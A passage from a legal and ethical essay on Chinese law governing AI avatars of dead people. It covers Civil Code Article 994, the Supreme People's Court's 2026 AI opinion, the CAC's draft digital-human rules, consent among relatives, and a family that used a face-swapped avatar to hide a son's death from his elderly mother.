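Some hold that the article protects the grieving family, because the dead star is no longer a person in civil law and so can't have an interest in her own face. The wording gives this view some support, since it lets relatives sue without describing them as acting on the dead person's behalf. If the wrong is the relatives' suffering, a daughter who hasn't suffered has little to complain about.

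Others think Article 994 protects the dead person. They argue that people keep a limited legal capacity after death where their dignity is at stake, and they can point to the Supreme People's Court's reply in the Lotus Girl case, which recognised the dead woman's own reputation. If a reputation can survive death, so can a likeness, since neither depends on a living body. The star's daughter would then be suing over harm to her mother's likeness and wouldn't need to prove her own distress.

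Cheng argues that the relatives' claim protects the dead star rather than the family, partly because of when it arises. While a star is alive, only the star can sue over unauthorized use of their likeness. The relatives' claim begins at death, so Cheng infers that it must concern interests that survive the person. This isn't very convincing, because a family's grief also begins at death.

Cheng has a better argument from the list in Article 994, which requires harm to something of the dead person's, such as their name, likeness or reputation. If the article were only about the family's feelings, the list would merely be a condition relatives had to meet before claiming for their distress. The Lu Xun case also fits Cheng's reading, since the court treated an offer for sale as an infringement.

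Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation amended in 2020, judges are to support relatives who claim damages for mental distress after someone harms a dead person's name or likeness. A defender of the family view could take this to mean that the claim exists to compensate relatives for their distress. Cheng takes it to mean that distress claims are the most likely to succeed, but that other claims remain possible. On Cheng's reading, the daughter could make the tea company stop and might recover money based on her own loss or the company's gains. Cheng would also let a relative refuse an educational avatar of a famous scientist, even if it had upset nobody.

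Courts that find for the relatives usually order the defendant to stop using the likeness and apologise. They set compensation rather loosely, considering how widely, how long and how maliciously the defendant used it.

But the theory matters only if somebody sues. Even if Article 994 does protect the dead, no private person can bring the case if the daughter likes the advertisement or the star has no close relatives left. Public prosecutors can sue over harm to martyrs' names and likenesses when it damages the public interest, but they cannot do this for an ordinary film star.

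### Whether selling avatars exploits the dead

A critic might think the tea company wronged the star even if nobody can sue it. In 2024 one Weibo user wrote that using AI resurrection to promote paid services was disrespectful to the dead and rubbed salt into their families' wounds. The tea advertisement has not hurt any relatives, so only the charge of disrespect could apply to it.

Hong and Ruan make a fuller version of this complaint, arguing that the seller of an avatar gets money and the family gets comfort, while the dead person whose face and voice they use has no say. They also object to tiered pricing, which in their view extends inequality beyond death because whether someone is recreated, and how completely, depends on money.

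The complaint about prices is the weaker of the two. Rich families have always bought grander funerals, and a cheap talking photo doesn't obviously wrong the person in it. Profit can't be the whole problem either, because undertakers, biographers and record companies all make money from the dead, and few people would object to a shop selling Coco Lee's albums.

Lee made those albums herself, but not the speech to her fans. Zhang (2025), in *Preservation vs. Fabrication*, makes a similar distinction for art. He accepts using AI to carry out what a dead artist verifiably intended, but considers using it to fabricate new works a fundamental transgression. By the same reasoning, an engineer could use AI to restore one of Lee's damaged recordings, but not to fabricate a farewell message from her.

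*The Resurrection Will Not Be Televised* (P'ng, 2024), an American study of legal remedies, distinguishes harm to dignity from harm to property. The distinction matters here because a fee might make up for lost income but not for false words attributed to the dead. P'ng's examples of what people can do with the dead range from turning celebrities into products to "abusive puppeteering". Huang also lists the violation of human dignity as an ethical problem of avatars, separate from the risk that mourners will depend on them.

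Many people care, while they are alive, about what others will do in their name after they die, which is one reason they make wills. That is a reason to object to the video of Lee, even though she will never see it or feel embarrassed by it. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, an article in the California Law Review, discusses whether the law needs a counterpart to the right to privacy that would let people prevent their own unauthorised reanimation. Such a right would protect a choice people make while alive. It would be of little help to Lee or Qiao, who died before they had much reason to think about the matter.

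This objection also applies to avatars that the family approves. A relative's permission resolves the complaint that Qiao's father made, but if it is wrong to invent words for someone who can't disown them, the family is doing wrong too. Cheng is less concerned about private use and thinks society should generally encourage it because it comforts people. This view has some merit, since a birthday song at home doesn't deceive anyone or sell anything. The objection is strongest when a business has a dead person's avatar express new opinions or endorsements in public.

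### The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its first guidance devoted to disputes about AI. Paragraph 4 mentions "AI resurrection of the dead" along with face-swapping and voice-cloning. It directs courts to support close relatives who sue under Article 994 when someone "without authorisation makes or uses a virtual digital image of the deceased" and so harms the dead person's name, likeness or reputation. Anyone who uses generative AI to process a dead person's name or likeness must also respect public order and good morals.

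The opinion is a policy document that guides courts in applying existing laws. It creates no new law but carries considerable authority in practice, as Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship* (2026) infers from an official article that the court's judicial committee approved the draft in principle but told the drafters to address issues including the rights of the dead. If so, the court's senior judges thought those rights too important to leave out.

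The highest court's opinion helps families like Qiao's mainly by removing any doubt among judges that Article 994 covers avatars, as lawyers had argued since 2024. It requires harm to the dead person's name, likeness or reputation, which fits Cheng's reading of the article, and it doesn't mention the relatives' distress. But it refers judges to Article 994 without explaining whom the article protects, so it doesn't settle that dispute.

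The phrase "without authorisation" also doesn't specify whether a maker needs the dead person's authorisation or the family's, and the CAC draft's consent rule has the same gap. The opinion treats the living and the dead slightly differently. A living person can win by showing that someone generated a recognisable digital figure of them without consent and used and publicised it, while a dead person's relatives must show that the avatar harmed the name, likeness or reputation. A judge might decide that any unauthorised avatar harms the likeness, or might require more than a lack of authorisation.

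It is also unclear whether the opinion protects a dead person's voice. It has a separate sentence about cloning a living person's voice, but none about a dead person's. Its list of protected interests is open-ended, so a court could include the voice. This could matter a lot for a singer like Lee, whose voice was her livelihood.

Relatives must normally prove that the defendant was at fault, because the opinion makes ordinary fault liability the default for harm involving AI. Fault should be easy to prove against someone who deliberately recreated Qiao and posted the result, but it is harder to prove against the company whose software that person used. Under paragraph 7, the provider of a generative AI service becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after a rights holder notifies it of infringing content. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the sender's real identity. The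 paragraph doesn't mention the dead, but relatives who can sue under Article 994 could presumably send such a notice.

The opinion also applies injunctions to AI cases. In China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), Si Yanli, an official in the court's research office, gave the example of a person whose face someone had put into a fake sexual video. If the victim has evidence, and delay would cause harm that is hard to repair, a court can order the user to stop. As Xinhua also reported, it can order online platforms and AI providers to act promptly to limit the damage. An injunction would suit celebrity videos much better than an ordinary lawsuit, which might end long after the videos had been widely watched.

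Si's victim was alive, however, and Article 997 of the Civil Code, the basis for these injunctions, lets people apply when someone is infringing, or is about to infringe, their own personality rights. A father who applies over a video of his dead son may have to persuade the judge that he qualifies. He can argue that the video infringes his own interests if Article 994 protects the family. If the article protects the dead, he needs the court to let him act on his son's behalf, so the theory that helps the tea star's daughter could make an injunction harder to get.

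Courts have already ruled on AI copies of living people. According to National Law Review, the Beijing Internet Court has held that personality rights extend to a person's virtual image, and that creating or using an AI-generated one without permission infringes them. The Supreme People's Court designated that case as typical, making it a model for other judges. 人民日报's *AI换脸拟声、AI复活逝者，最高法划红线了！* (2026) describes another case, in which a well-known actor sued the makers and broadcasters of a short drama over an AI-generated face that closely resembled the actor's own. The court rejected "technical coincidence" as an excuse and ordered a written apology and compensation. Someone who posts a video as a tribute to Coco Lee could hardly use that excuse, since the resemblance is intended.

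## The 2026 draft rules and who could consent for a dead person

Qiao Renliang's father could ask for the videos of his son to be removed only after strangers had posted them. Lawsuits, too, usually come after someone has made the avatar. The CAC draft would require consent before a company uses a person's face or voice to build a digital human. A living actor can give that consent himself, but it isn't obvious that anyone can give it for a dead person.

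### Why the CAC wrote the draft

The experts who explained the draft to the Chinese press mostly worried about deception. Du Cuilan, deputy director of the national computer emergency response centre, called digital humans "highly deceptive and realistic", according to Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes*. She thought people might use them to spread rumours, incite crime or trick others into buying things. In China National Radio's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026), the legal scholar Liu Xiaochun gave the example of someone using a digital human to get past face or voice recognition and register accounts.

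Neither worry has much to do with Zhang Xinyu, who knows that her father is dead and that a company made the figure on her screen. Duan Zhichao and three other lawyers at the firm Han Kun discuss a situation closer to hers in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026). They point out that once an AI system has a lifelike face, voice and expressions, its user may start to feel that she is dealing with a particular person, such as a dead relative, rather than using a tool.

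The companion rules govern how an AI system behaves towards its user, while the draft rules govern whose identity the system takes on. An avatar that a mourner talks to for years could fall under both. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026), published the day the companion rules took effect, reports that they already forbid services to pander to users or encourage a dependence that damages their real relationships.

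The draft has 27 articles in five chapters: general provisions, protection of rights, service standards, supervision and legal liability, and supplementary provisions. Much of it repeats or extends existing law. CGTN (2026) lists the Personal Information Protection Law among the laws it is based on, and lawyers writing on the legal site Mondaq note that its consent rules overlap with existing protections for people's data and likeness. The CAC also wants the industry to grow, and Biometric Update reported that the draft encourages the use of digital humans "in every field".

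The regulator stopped taking comments on 6 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* has since listed the draft's status as "processing consultation". Three months later, the law professor Chen Bing was still urging the authorities to bring it into effect quickly in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (Chen Bing, 2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December. This draft has taken longer than the companion rules, which were published about two and a half months after their comment period ended. The CAC may be rewriting it or may have other priorities.

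### What counts as a digital human, and who answers for it

The lawyer Xiangxiang Ma translates the draft's full definition of a digital human in CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). A digital human exists in a non-physical world, has a human appearance and features such as a voice or personality, and is driven by either a real person or a computer. Its makers use computer graphics, digital image processing or AI.

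The definition allows a real person to operate the avatar, so it seems to cover a call in which an employee uses a dead man's face and voice, as well as an avatar that generates its own replies. It does not depend on whether the person copied is alive. However, Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* explains that the rules would apply only to internet information services offered to the public in China.

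The draft divides responsibility among three main roles:

- A **provider** offers digital human services. Ma's examples are platforms with tools for making virtual humans and businesses that use them for customer service.
- A **technical supporter** supplies the technology behind the service, such as an AI model or cloud computing.
- A **service user** uses the service to produce, reproduce or publish information.

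The platforms that spread the content have duties of their own, and some lawyers count them as a fourth role.

Yu Xun, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, told China National Radio that service users are on the list because AI tools now let anyone create and publish a digital human. Responsibility for complex technology used to fall mainly on a few large platforms and service companies, he said. He thinks the draft turns people from consumers of technology into people who share responsibility for it. This makes sense in the Coco Lee case, because individuals made the videos and chose her words, and a rule that covered only the software company would not have applied to them.

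The draft's duties for service users make less sense for a mourner than for a business. According to Duan and colleagues, service users would have the same responsibilities as providers for disclosing that the figure is a digital human, reviewing content and responding to emergencies. In *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* (Huang Chunlin, 2026), a guide to the draft for retailers, the Shanghai lawyer Huang Chunlin says Article 15 would also require both providers and service users to monitor risks, keep logs, set up reminders against addiction and employ enough staff for the size of their business. A livestream shop can do that, but if a bereaved daughter counted as a service user, she would have to do the same to talk to an avatar of her father.

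A daughter who only talks to the avatar at home may well not count as a service user. Huang Chunlin separates service users, who make, copy or publish content, from people who only receive the service, such as shoppers talking to a virtual assistant. The daughter looks more like a shopper, but she also supplies the photographs and prompts every reply, so a regulator could say that she helps to produce content. If she posted a clip of the conversation on Weibo, she would almost certainly become a service user.

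Ma criticizes the draft for naming different roles but giving them broadly similar duties. She also objects to holding small platforms to the same standards as large ones, which already have the reviewers and software to comply. She would like the CAC to follow the European Union's Digital Services Act, which puts heavier duties on the biggest platforms. Her criticism applies to this trade, in which even a well-known firm such as Super Brain has served only a little over a thousand families. A rule requiring human review of every private conversation might push small firms out of the market without making their customers any safer.

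Chen Bing is more enthusiastic. He reads the draft as making whoever actually controls a digital human ultimately responsible for it. For a scripted video, that would be the person who wrote the script. This rule is harder to apply to an avatar that generates its own answers. The daughter decides when to talk and what to ask, but the company trained the model and can change it. If the avatar advised her to stop taking her medication, it would be odd to hold her responsible for asking the question.

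### Article 7 and the proposed fines

Article 7 contains the main consent rule. In Huang Chunlin's paraphrase, any organisation or individual that uses a natural person's sensitive personal information for modelling, image generation, scene construction or similar work must fully inform that person and obtain their separate consent. Sensitive personal information includes faces and voiceprints, so almost any convincing avatar of a real person would need this consent. Accepting a company's general terms would not count as separate consent.

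Duan and colleagues report that if someone withdraws consent, the company must shut down and deregister the digital human. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* says the company must also delete the personal information. Tang (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, reports a related rule against making a digital human with the identifiable traits of a specific natural person without that person's consent. This rule would apply even to a lookalike that an artist drew by hand, without processing anyone's biometric data.

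Huang Chunlin warns companies that consent a person can withdraw at any time is a weak basis for an expensive product. He advises them to specify in the contract how long the permission lasts, how they will take the digital human down and what will happen to old material. His advice is for brands that copy a hired performer, who can read the contract, negotiate it and later withdraw. Article 7 seems to be written for a person who can do all three.

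Under Article 24, the regulator could first issue a warning, criticize the company publicly and order it to fix the violation by a deadline. If the company refused, or the case was serious, the regulator could suspend the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A violation that endangered people's lives or health and had harmful consequences would bring a fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

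These fines are small, and the minimum is no more than Super Brain charges for its most expensive avatar, so suspension would probably deter a company more. A company that copied a face without valid consent could already be fined much more under the Personal Information Protection Law than under Article 24, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases.

### Whether the draft mentions the dead

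According to Duan and colleagues, the draft has rules for using "the personality interests of the deceased", which the companion rules don't cover. They don't explain what the draft's rules require or who could give permission under them. Huang Chunlin and Ma don't mention such rules, but Huang was writing for shops, which mostly hire living performers, and Ma only outlines the chapter on rights.

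A provision on the dead might name the relatives who can consent, or it might only require companies to respect a dead person's reputation, which families can already defend in court under Article 994 of the Civil Code. There is some reason to expect the second version, because Duan and colleagues mention the provision in the same sentence as protection for well-known pen names, stage names and online names, which the Civil Code already provides. If the draft is repeating the Code there, it may well be doing the same for the dead.

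If the provision names someone who can consent for the dead person, that solves much of the problem. Otherwise, lawyers will have to apply Article 7, which requires the natural person's own consent, to someone who can no longer give it. The deep synthesis rules already require separate consent and raise the same difficulty.

### A hypothetical order from a daughter

In a hypothetical case similar to Zhang's, a daughter's father has died of cancer and left no instructions about AI. She gives Super Brain his photographs, voice messages and old chats, and the company makes an avatar that she talks to at home. The example assumes that the CAC has issued Article 7 as drafted, with no provision that names who may consent for the dead.

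The avatar is a digital human because it looks like a man, has a voice and holds conversations. Super Brain is the provider because it offers the service to anyone who pays. The firm behind the general language model is a technical supporter. The daughter is probably only a recipient, unless she publishes something.

Super Brain needs the father's face and voice, which are clearly sensitive personal information. His messages may also describe his cancer treatment, and Chinese law treats medical information as sensitive too. Some chats may reveal as much about living people, such as a friend who wrote to him about her own illness. If the company used her messages to build the avatar, it might need her separate consent, which she could still refuse.

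Whether the family's consent, which Super Brain already gets, would satisfy Article 7 depends on how one reads the words "natural person".

#### Nobody can consent for him

On a literal reading, the article requires the consent of the person whose data the company uses. That person is the father, who is dead, so Super Brain couldn't make the avatar. It could copy only people who had agreed while alive, perhaps by signing a form in hospital or recording a statement along with their voice samples.

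This reading is the most respectful of the dead. It also fits the idea of separate consent, which is supposed to come from someone who understands a particular use of their own data. Few people over 70 who died in 2023 can have had any view about a conversational copy of themselves, so it's hard to argue that they agreed to one.

But it would also end most of the trade, and a regulator that wanted to do that would surely have done so openly. The CAC encourages the use of digital humans in every field. If Duan and colleagues are right that the draft contains rules for using the personality interests of the dead, its drafters presumably expected some uses to be lawful. Companies have also sold these avatars for more than three years under the deep synthesis rules, which include a very similar consent rule, and there seems to be no public case in which a regulator rejected the family's permission.

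Article 49 of the Personal Information Protection Law gives this reading little support. It lets close relatives copy a dead person's data for their own lawful and legitimate interests, which would be strange if nobody could ever use the copies for anything personal. It also lets people make arrangements that bind their relatives after death, so consent a father gave while alive could plausibly remain valid after he died.

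#### Article 7 protects only the living

People stop being subjects of civil law when they die, so a lawyer could argue that the father is no longer a natural person and that Article 7 doesn't apply to his data. Super Brain would then need nobody's consent under that article. The family could still rely on Article 994.

The existence of Article 49 supports this argument a little. If the ordinary rules on personal information still applied after death, the legislature wouldn't have needed a special article to give relatives some of the dead person's rights. But the article's wording weakens the argument. It refers to the dead person's "personal information", so the father's face scan evidently remains his personal information after he dies.

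The practical results are also hard to defend. A stranger could make an avatar of the father without asking his daughter, and she could act only after it had done some harm. Qiao's father was in much the same position in 2024, and the consent rule would not have helped him. If an actor refused permission, a company could even wait until the actor died and then build the avatar.

#### The family consents in his place

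Super Brain acts as if close relatives can consent for the dead, and Cheng reads the Civil Code as allowing this. The Supreme People's Court's opinion is consistent with this view, since its phrase "without authorisation" would be odd if nobody could authorise an avatar of a dead person.

Article 49 is the most likely source of the relatives' power to consent, though it does not clearly give them that power. It lists the rights to consult, copy, correct and delete, followed by "etc.", and refers to the rights in the same chapter of the law, while the rules on giving consent are in a different chapter. However, the chapter opens with Article 44, which gives people the right to know about and decide on the handling of their data, and a defender of the family's power could argue that the "etc." includes this right.

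Even if that fails, the right to delete gives relatives a good deal of control. A daughter who can have her father's recordings erased can stop most avatars of him. But that right doesn't automatically let her consent to an avatar on his behalf. Article 49 also lets relatives act only for "their own" lawful interests. Comfort in mourning probably counts, but it is less clear that the legislature meant the article to cover a son who rents out his father's face for advertisements.

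The case for letting the family decide therefore rests more on practical reasons than on legal wording. Requiring the family's consent would allow the private avatars that mourners want and stop strangers from making public ones, and companies already work this way. If the CAC issues Article 7 without saying who can consent for a dead person, regulators and courts will most likely accept the consent of close relatives. It would be much better if the final version named them.

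### If the father had refused in writing

Suppose the father had left a note saying, "Don't let anyone make an AI of me." If nobody can consent for the dead, the avatar was already unlawful and the note changes nothing. If Article 7 protects only the living, the note has no effect under that article, which is another reason to doubt that reading.

The note matters most if relatives can consent. Article 49 gives them rights unless the dead person "arranged otherwise" while alive, so if the daughter's power to consent comes from that article, his refusal should override it.

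However, the exception could be read too broadly, as cancelling all the relatives' rights, including the right to have the father's data deleted. If the daughter ordered the avatar anyway, her brother would then have no right under Article 49 to stop it, and the father's note would protect the company that ignored it. A court should read the note as forbidding an avatar, but not as forbidding the father's children to have one removed.

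Article 49 doesn't specify what form an arrangement must take. A will would obviously count. If a man said over dinner that talking pictures of dead people are creepy, the remark might express his opinion as well as a will would, but it would be hard to prove, and he might have felt differently about a private avatar for a daughter who missed him.

The company also has a practical problem because the customer is usually its only source of information. Super Brain could ask the daughter to declare that her father had never objected, but if she badly wanted the avatar, she might not mention the note. Asking a second relative would help, but it would add work to an order that may bring in only 1,000 yuan.

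Chinese law on organ donation is a useful comparison. Under Article 1006 of the Civil Code, adults with full capacity can decide for themselves whether to donate. If someone dies without having refused, the spouse, adult children and parents can decide jointly, in writing, to donate the organs, but they can't override a refusal. The same rule for avatars would stop the daughter whose father left the note from making one, but would let a family go ahead if he had said nothing.

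A family that donates a kidney gets nothing for itself, whereas the daughter who consents to the avatar is also the customer who wants it. She may sincerely believe that her father would have agreed, but her own interest makes her a poor judge of that. This strengthens the case for requiring relatives to consider what the dead person would have wanted, rather than what would comfort them.

### If her brother objects

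Suppose next that the father left no note and the daughter's brother finds the idea grotesque. Article 994 would let either sibling sue an outsider, but it doesn't provide a way to settle a dispute between them.

Article 49 doesn't settle disputes between relatives either. It gives its rights to "close relatives", which in the Civil Code means the spouse, parents, children, brothers and sisters, grandparents and grandchildren. It sets no order among them and has no voting rule. The daughter could ask for a copy of her father's voice messages, and her brother could ask for their deletion the next day. The outcome might depend on who applied first.

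The organ donation rule would give the brother a veto, because the relatives must decide together. A veto is sensible for organ removal because it is irreversible, but an avatar is easier to undo, since a company can switch it off. A veto also seems harsh when a woman wants to talk to an avatar of her father in her own home, particularly if her brother hadn't visited him in ten years.

If any one relative can consent, by contrast, that person can override the others. The daughter might have the avatar congratulate the couple at a wedding her brother is attending, even if he objects. AFP reported that Super Brain gets consent from "family members", but not whether it asks all of them or what it does when one refuses.

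*“数字逝者”技术的媒介性与关系型规制* (Chen Xiyi, 2025) offers a way between these positions. Chen, a legal scholar, criticises proposals based on who owns a dead person's data, what that person decided in life, or advance limits on the technology. She thinks they pay too little attention to relationships among the living and between the living and the dead. In her view, an avatar is justified by the connection it maintains. Because that connection belongs to more than one person, she would move from individual consent towards negotiation among the people affected.

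Chen Xiyi separates private mourning, collective mourning in a shared space, and mourning that becomes public because someone has made a private act visible to others. This distinction helps decide how much say the brother should have. If his sister uses the avatar alone, it affects him only slightly, and his dislike of it seems a weak reason to stop her. If she wants to play it at the grave during Qingming, when he will be there too, he should have much more say. If she wants to post it online, that would expose their father to strangers, and it would be reasonable to require every child and the widow to agree.

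Negotiation can fail, especially if the brother and sister have been arguing since childhood. A court would then need a default rule. A fairly good one would allow private use by any spouse, child or parent but require agreement for shared or public use. It would still leave the hard case of a widow who objects even to her daughter's private conversations with the avatar because she thinks they dishonour her husband. A legislature could reasonably give a spouse's objection more weight than a brother's, but none of these Chinese rules clearly does so for avatars.

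### If the daughter changes her mind

Finally, suppose nobody objected, but the daughter later wants to stop using the avatar. She can stop logging in or cancel her subscription without withdrawing any consent. The legal question comes up if she wants the avatar deleted, for example because talking to it has begun to make her feel worse.

Under Article 7, the person who withdraws consent seems to be the person who gave it. If relatives can consent in the father's place, it would be natural to let them withdraw that consent too. Otherwise a daughter could authorise the avatar but not end it, which would give her less control than a living actor has over a digital copy of himself. If Article 7 protects only the living, she has no consent to withdraw and would have to rely on the right to deletion in Article 49 or on her contract.

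The case is more complicated if the father consented before he died. He can no longer withdraw his consent, and it isn't clear that his daughter should be able to withdraw it for him. He might have recorded hours of stories for grandchildren too young to remember him, knowing that she found the project morbid. His recording looks like an arrangement that Article 49 would put ahead of the relatives' wishes, so she should probably be free to stop using the avatar but not to take it away from the rest of the family.

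The same conflict can arise when the relatives gave the consent. The daughter might have ordered the avatar, for example, and her mother might now talk to it every evening. If the daughter withdraws and Super Brain must deregister it, the mother loses her husband's voice a second time through a decision she had no part in. If the mother can keep it running against her daughter's wishes, the daughter's right to withdraw has little effect. The comparison with organ donation doesn't help here, because a donor can't withdraw consent after the transplant.

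A contract could prevent some of these disputes. Huang Chunlin advises retailers to settle at the start how long the permission lasts and what happens if it is withdrawn, and this would work for families too. The order form could name everyone who consented, specify whether one person's withdrawal is enough, and require the company to notify the others before it shuts the avatar down. A clause that banned withdrawal altogether would probably be unenforceable, since Article 7 treats withdrawal as a right. A waiting period of a month or so would be easier to defend, and it would give the mother time to talk to her daughter.

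## The mother who was not told that her son was dead

In a case that spread on Chinese social media in April 2026, a family hired Super Brain to make an avatar of a man who had died in a car accident, so that it could talk to his mother on video calls. She was about 80, had heart disease and lived in the eastern province of Shandong. He was her only child, and the family feared what the news of his death would do to her. She did not know she was talking to an avatar, unlike the daughter in the hypothetical order, who ordered the avatar herself.

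### What happened on the calls

Tangermann's *Mother Reportedly Doesn’t Know Her Son Died Because She’s Been Talking to* reports that the dead man's son approached Zhang Zewei, the founder of Super Brain. The family supplied photographs, videos and recordings. NDTV's *Family In China Creates AI Clone To Keep Son Alive For Elderly* reports that these included samples of the man's local dialect, and that the avatar copied his habit of leaning forward when he spoke.

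CGTN, which describes the method most fully, reports that Zhang filmed himself performing the call with the dead man's face and voice laid over his own. Cheng places face-swapped calls like this in the middle of the market. The mother was talking to Zhang, a businessman from Nanjing. Speaking as her son, he told her that he had moved to another city for work. She asked whether he was eating and sleeping properly, and when he would come home. He answered that he was too busy to talk for long, and that he would come back to look after her once he had made enough money.

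The accounts disagree about when this took place. Yan, in *China family creates AI clone to comfort elderly mum after only son*, cites the Chinese outlet Litchi News and dates the son's death to the beginning of 2025. But CGTN dates Zhang's original video to July 2023 and puts the call more than a year after the accident, so the son would have died by 2022. CGTN's date seems more likely, because it drew on Zhang's own video and old clips often resurface as news. Tangermann could not find the Litchi News story or independently verify Zhang's claims. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Zhang, who sells the service.

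It is also unclear how long the deception lasted, since none of the reports gives a number of months. CGTN and NDTV both describe daily calls, which seem inconsistent with Zhang performing each one himself. Perhaps the calls were less frequent, or Super Brain later gave the family a system that generated its own replies. NDTV reported that the mother still didn't know about her son's death, but according to CGTN, Zhang told viewers that she had since died. No account mentions anyone telling her the truth, so if Zhang is right, she probably died believing that her son was working in another city.

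Super Brain had done this before. Sixth Tone's *Grieving in the Age of AI* describes a client called Yang, who asked Zhang to greet his grandmother on a call and keep it short, since a long conversation might make her suspicious. She noticed nothing. Other clients included families hiding a death or a prison sentence from old or very young relatives. Some people did this without a company. Lu's *China man uses deepfake technology to disguise himself as late father* describes a grandson who posed as his dead father in daily videos for his 91-year-old grandmother. The family had told her that her son was in hospital.

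### Zhang's defence and the public's reaction

Zhang told AFP the calls were a "well-intentioned lie". He had earlier joked to Litchi News that his business was "deceiving people's emotions", but also said it comforted the living. He told City News Service that he had seen old people take comfort in believing that a lost child was still "out there".

An avatar maker whose history closely matches Zhang's did have doubts at the start. In *“AI复活”的终点是疗愈*, a first-person account in Zhoushan Evening News (2024), he recalls his first order, from a friend whose family was hiding a death from a 90-year-old grandmother. The technology posed no problem, but he didn't know whether he was doing the right thing. He went ahead, and after seeing the grandmother smile, he decided that the work was worthwhile and might even save people. Her smile is good evidence that the call made her happy that day, but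 not of how she would have felt if she had known she was talking to an avatar.

The hashtag's 90 million views indicate interest in the story, but the comments were divided. CGTN quoted one user who said they had seen "the positive side of AI" for the first time in a long while. Another accused Zhang of "exploiting goodwill for self-promotion". On the American site Reddit, one user predicted that the calls would hurt the woman more than the truth would. Others worried less about this family than about scammers, who could use the same technique.

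The complaint about self-promotion is partly justified. The family gave Zhang permission to publish the story, but the mother may still have been alive when he first posted the video. If viewers could recognise her, Article 1019 of the Civil Code required her consent, which her relatives couldn't give for her. Publishing the video also made it more likely that a neighbour would show it to her.

### Whether the family should have lied

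The family had a serious reason to lie. They had grounds to think a sudden shock was dangerous for a woman of her age with a bad heart, and they weren't after her money. She couldn't have done anything for her son if she had known about the accident. Unlike the strangers who condemned them online, her relatives knew her, and one of them would have had to break the news.

But the calls were painful for her even while she believed they were real. She told the avatar that she was worried about him and missed him, and she kept asking about a visit. As far as she knew, her only child had moved away, never came home and was usually too busy to talk. The deception spared her from mourning him, but it left her worrying about him near the end of her life.

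She also lost the chance to mourn. She couldn't attend his funeral, visit his grave at Qingming or talk to his friends about him. On Wang's Confucian account, mourners should express their grief fully as well as restrain it, and she could do neither. The research on comfort does little to support the family's decision, because the users Li and Lan interviewed and the participants in the Colorado study all knew that the person was dead.

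Families hid deaths from frail relatives long before AI avatars existed. Without an avatar, this family could have told the mother that her son was busy, but after a few weeks she would probably have insisted on seeing him. A video call is about the best way for an old woman who can't travel to check that her son is all right, and the avatar made that check useless. A lie that might have lasted a month could now last until she died, which her family wanted but which makes the lie much harder to defend.

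In effect, the family was relying on her dying before she found out. If she had found out, she would have learned on the same day that her son was dead and that a stranger had been playing him. Her grandson, who should have comforted her, had arranged it. She might have gone back over every conversation and doubted the next video call from anyone. The shock the family feared would have come anyway, perhaps from a neighbour offering condolences, with no doctor in the room.

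Zhang's answer that Super Brain always gets the family's permission doesn't meet this objection, because that permission concerns the dead man's face and voice. No report suggests that the mother had lost the capacity to make her own decisions, and nobody asked her whether she was willing to be deceived. As a parent, she was among the first relatives whom Article 994 allows to act over harm to a dead person's likeness, so her claim to object to the avatar was as strong as her grandson's. She couldn't use it because he hadn't told her that her son was dead.

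CGTN reports that a clause in the CAC draft warns services against infringing a dead person's privacy without the relatives' knowledge. The report doesn't specify whether one relative's knowledge is enough. If every close relative had to know, a company could not lawfully accept an order meant to hide the death from a parent.

What the mother would have wanted matters more than what comforted her family. Some old people tell their children that they would rather not hear bad news, and if she had said so, the lie would be much easier to defend. Dementia would also change the case if it made her forget the death and suffer the same shock each time she was told. Neither seems to have applied here. A lie that lasted two weeks while she recovered from an operation would be easy to forgive, but planning to lie to her for the rest of her life, with no sign that she would have agreed, is hard to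 justify, even if her family did it out of love.

### A label on the screen

Article 13 of the CAC draft would make the deception very hard to sell. According to Duan and colleagues, it requires a prominent notice containing the words "digital human" to stay visible the whole time. Zhang couldn't avoid the rule by acting the part himself, because the draft also covers figures that a real person drives. The mother accepted the calls because she thought she was seeing an ordinary picture of her son. If the picture had carried a label, she would sooner or later have asked what it meant.

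A woman of 80 may have eyesight too poor to read the label, or may not know what "digital human" means, and her grandson could have told her that it was the name of the app. But Super Brain would then be relying on her failure to understand a warning that the law required it to give her, and a regulator would easily recognize that.

The draft less clearly covers a private family call, because it applies only to services offered to the public. A company could argue that one woman watching a call over a chat app isn't the public. The better reading is that coverage depends on who can buy the service, and Super Brain sells to any family that pays. Otherwise almost every custom-made avatar of the dead would fall outside the draft and its consent rule.

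The grandson might have duties too. Unlike Zhang Xinyu, who talks to her father's avatar herself, he used the service to show someone else a false picture. That makes him look much more like a service user, and he might have had to tell his grandmother himself that the figure was a digital human.

#### The labelling duties already in force

The deep synthesis rules have applied since January 2023 to anyone who uses the technology to provide internet information services in China. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, Xie, Ren and Zhou, three lawyers at Han Kun, list generated speech and virtual people among the technologies the rules cover. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on face swaps and imitated voices that could confuse or mislead the public. The mother was certainly misled, but it is unclear whether she counts as "the public", as it is under the draft.

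The labelling rules of September 2025 are more detailed. A generated video needs a visible notice on its opening frame and in a suitable place around the player. An annex to the accompanying national standard, GB 45438-2025, gives examples of labels for interactive screens, so its drafters considered interactive content as well as finished clips.

Article 9 of the labelling rules leaves a gap, because it lets a provider supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it. The provider must first state the user's labelling duty in the user agreement, and must keep a record for at least six months. The grandson could therefore have requested an unlabelled picture and promised to label it himself. He would have broken that promise when his grandmother answered the unlabelled call, but Super Brain would have had a defence. The draft proposes a duty to show the label throughout, which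 would make that defence much weaker.

If CGTN's date is right, only the deep synthesis rules were in force when the calls began. There seems to be no public report that a regulator acted against Super Brain over the calls.

### The ban on simulating an old person's relatives

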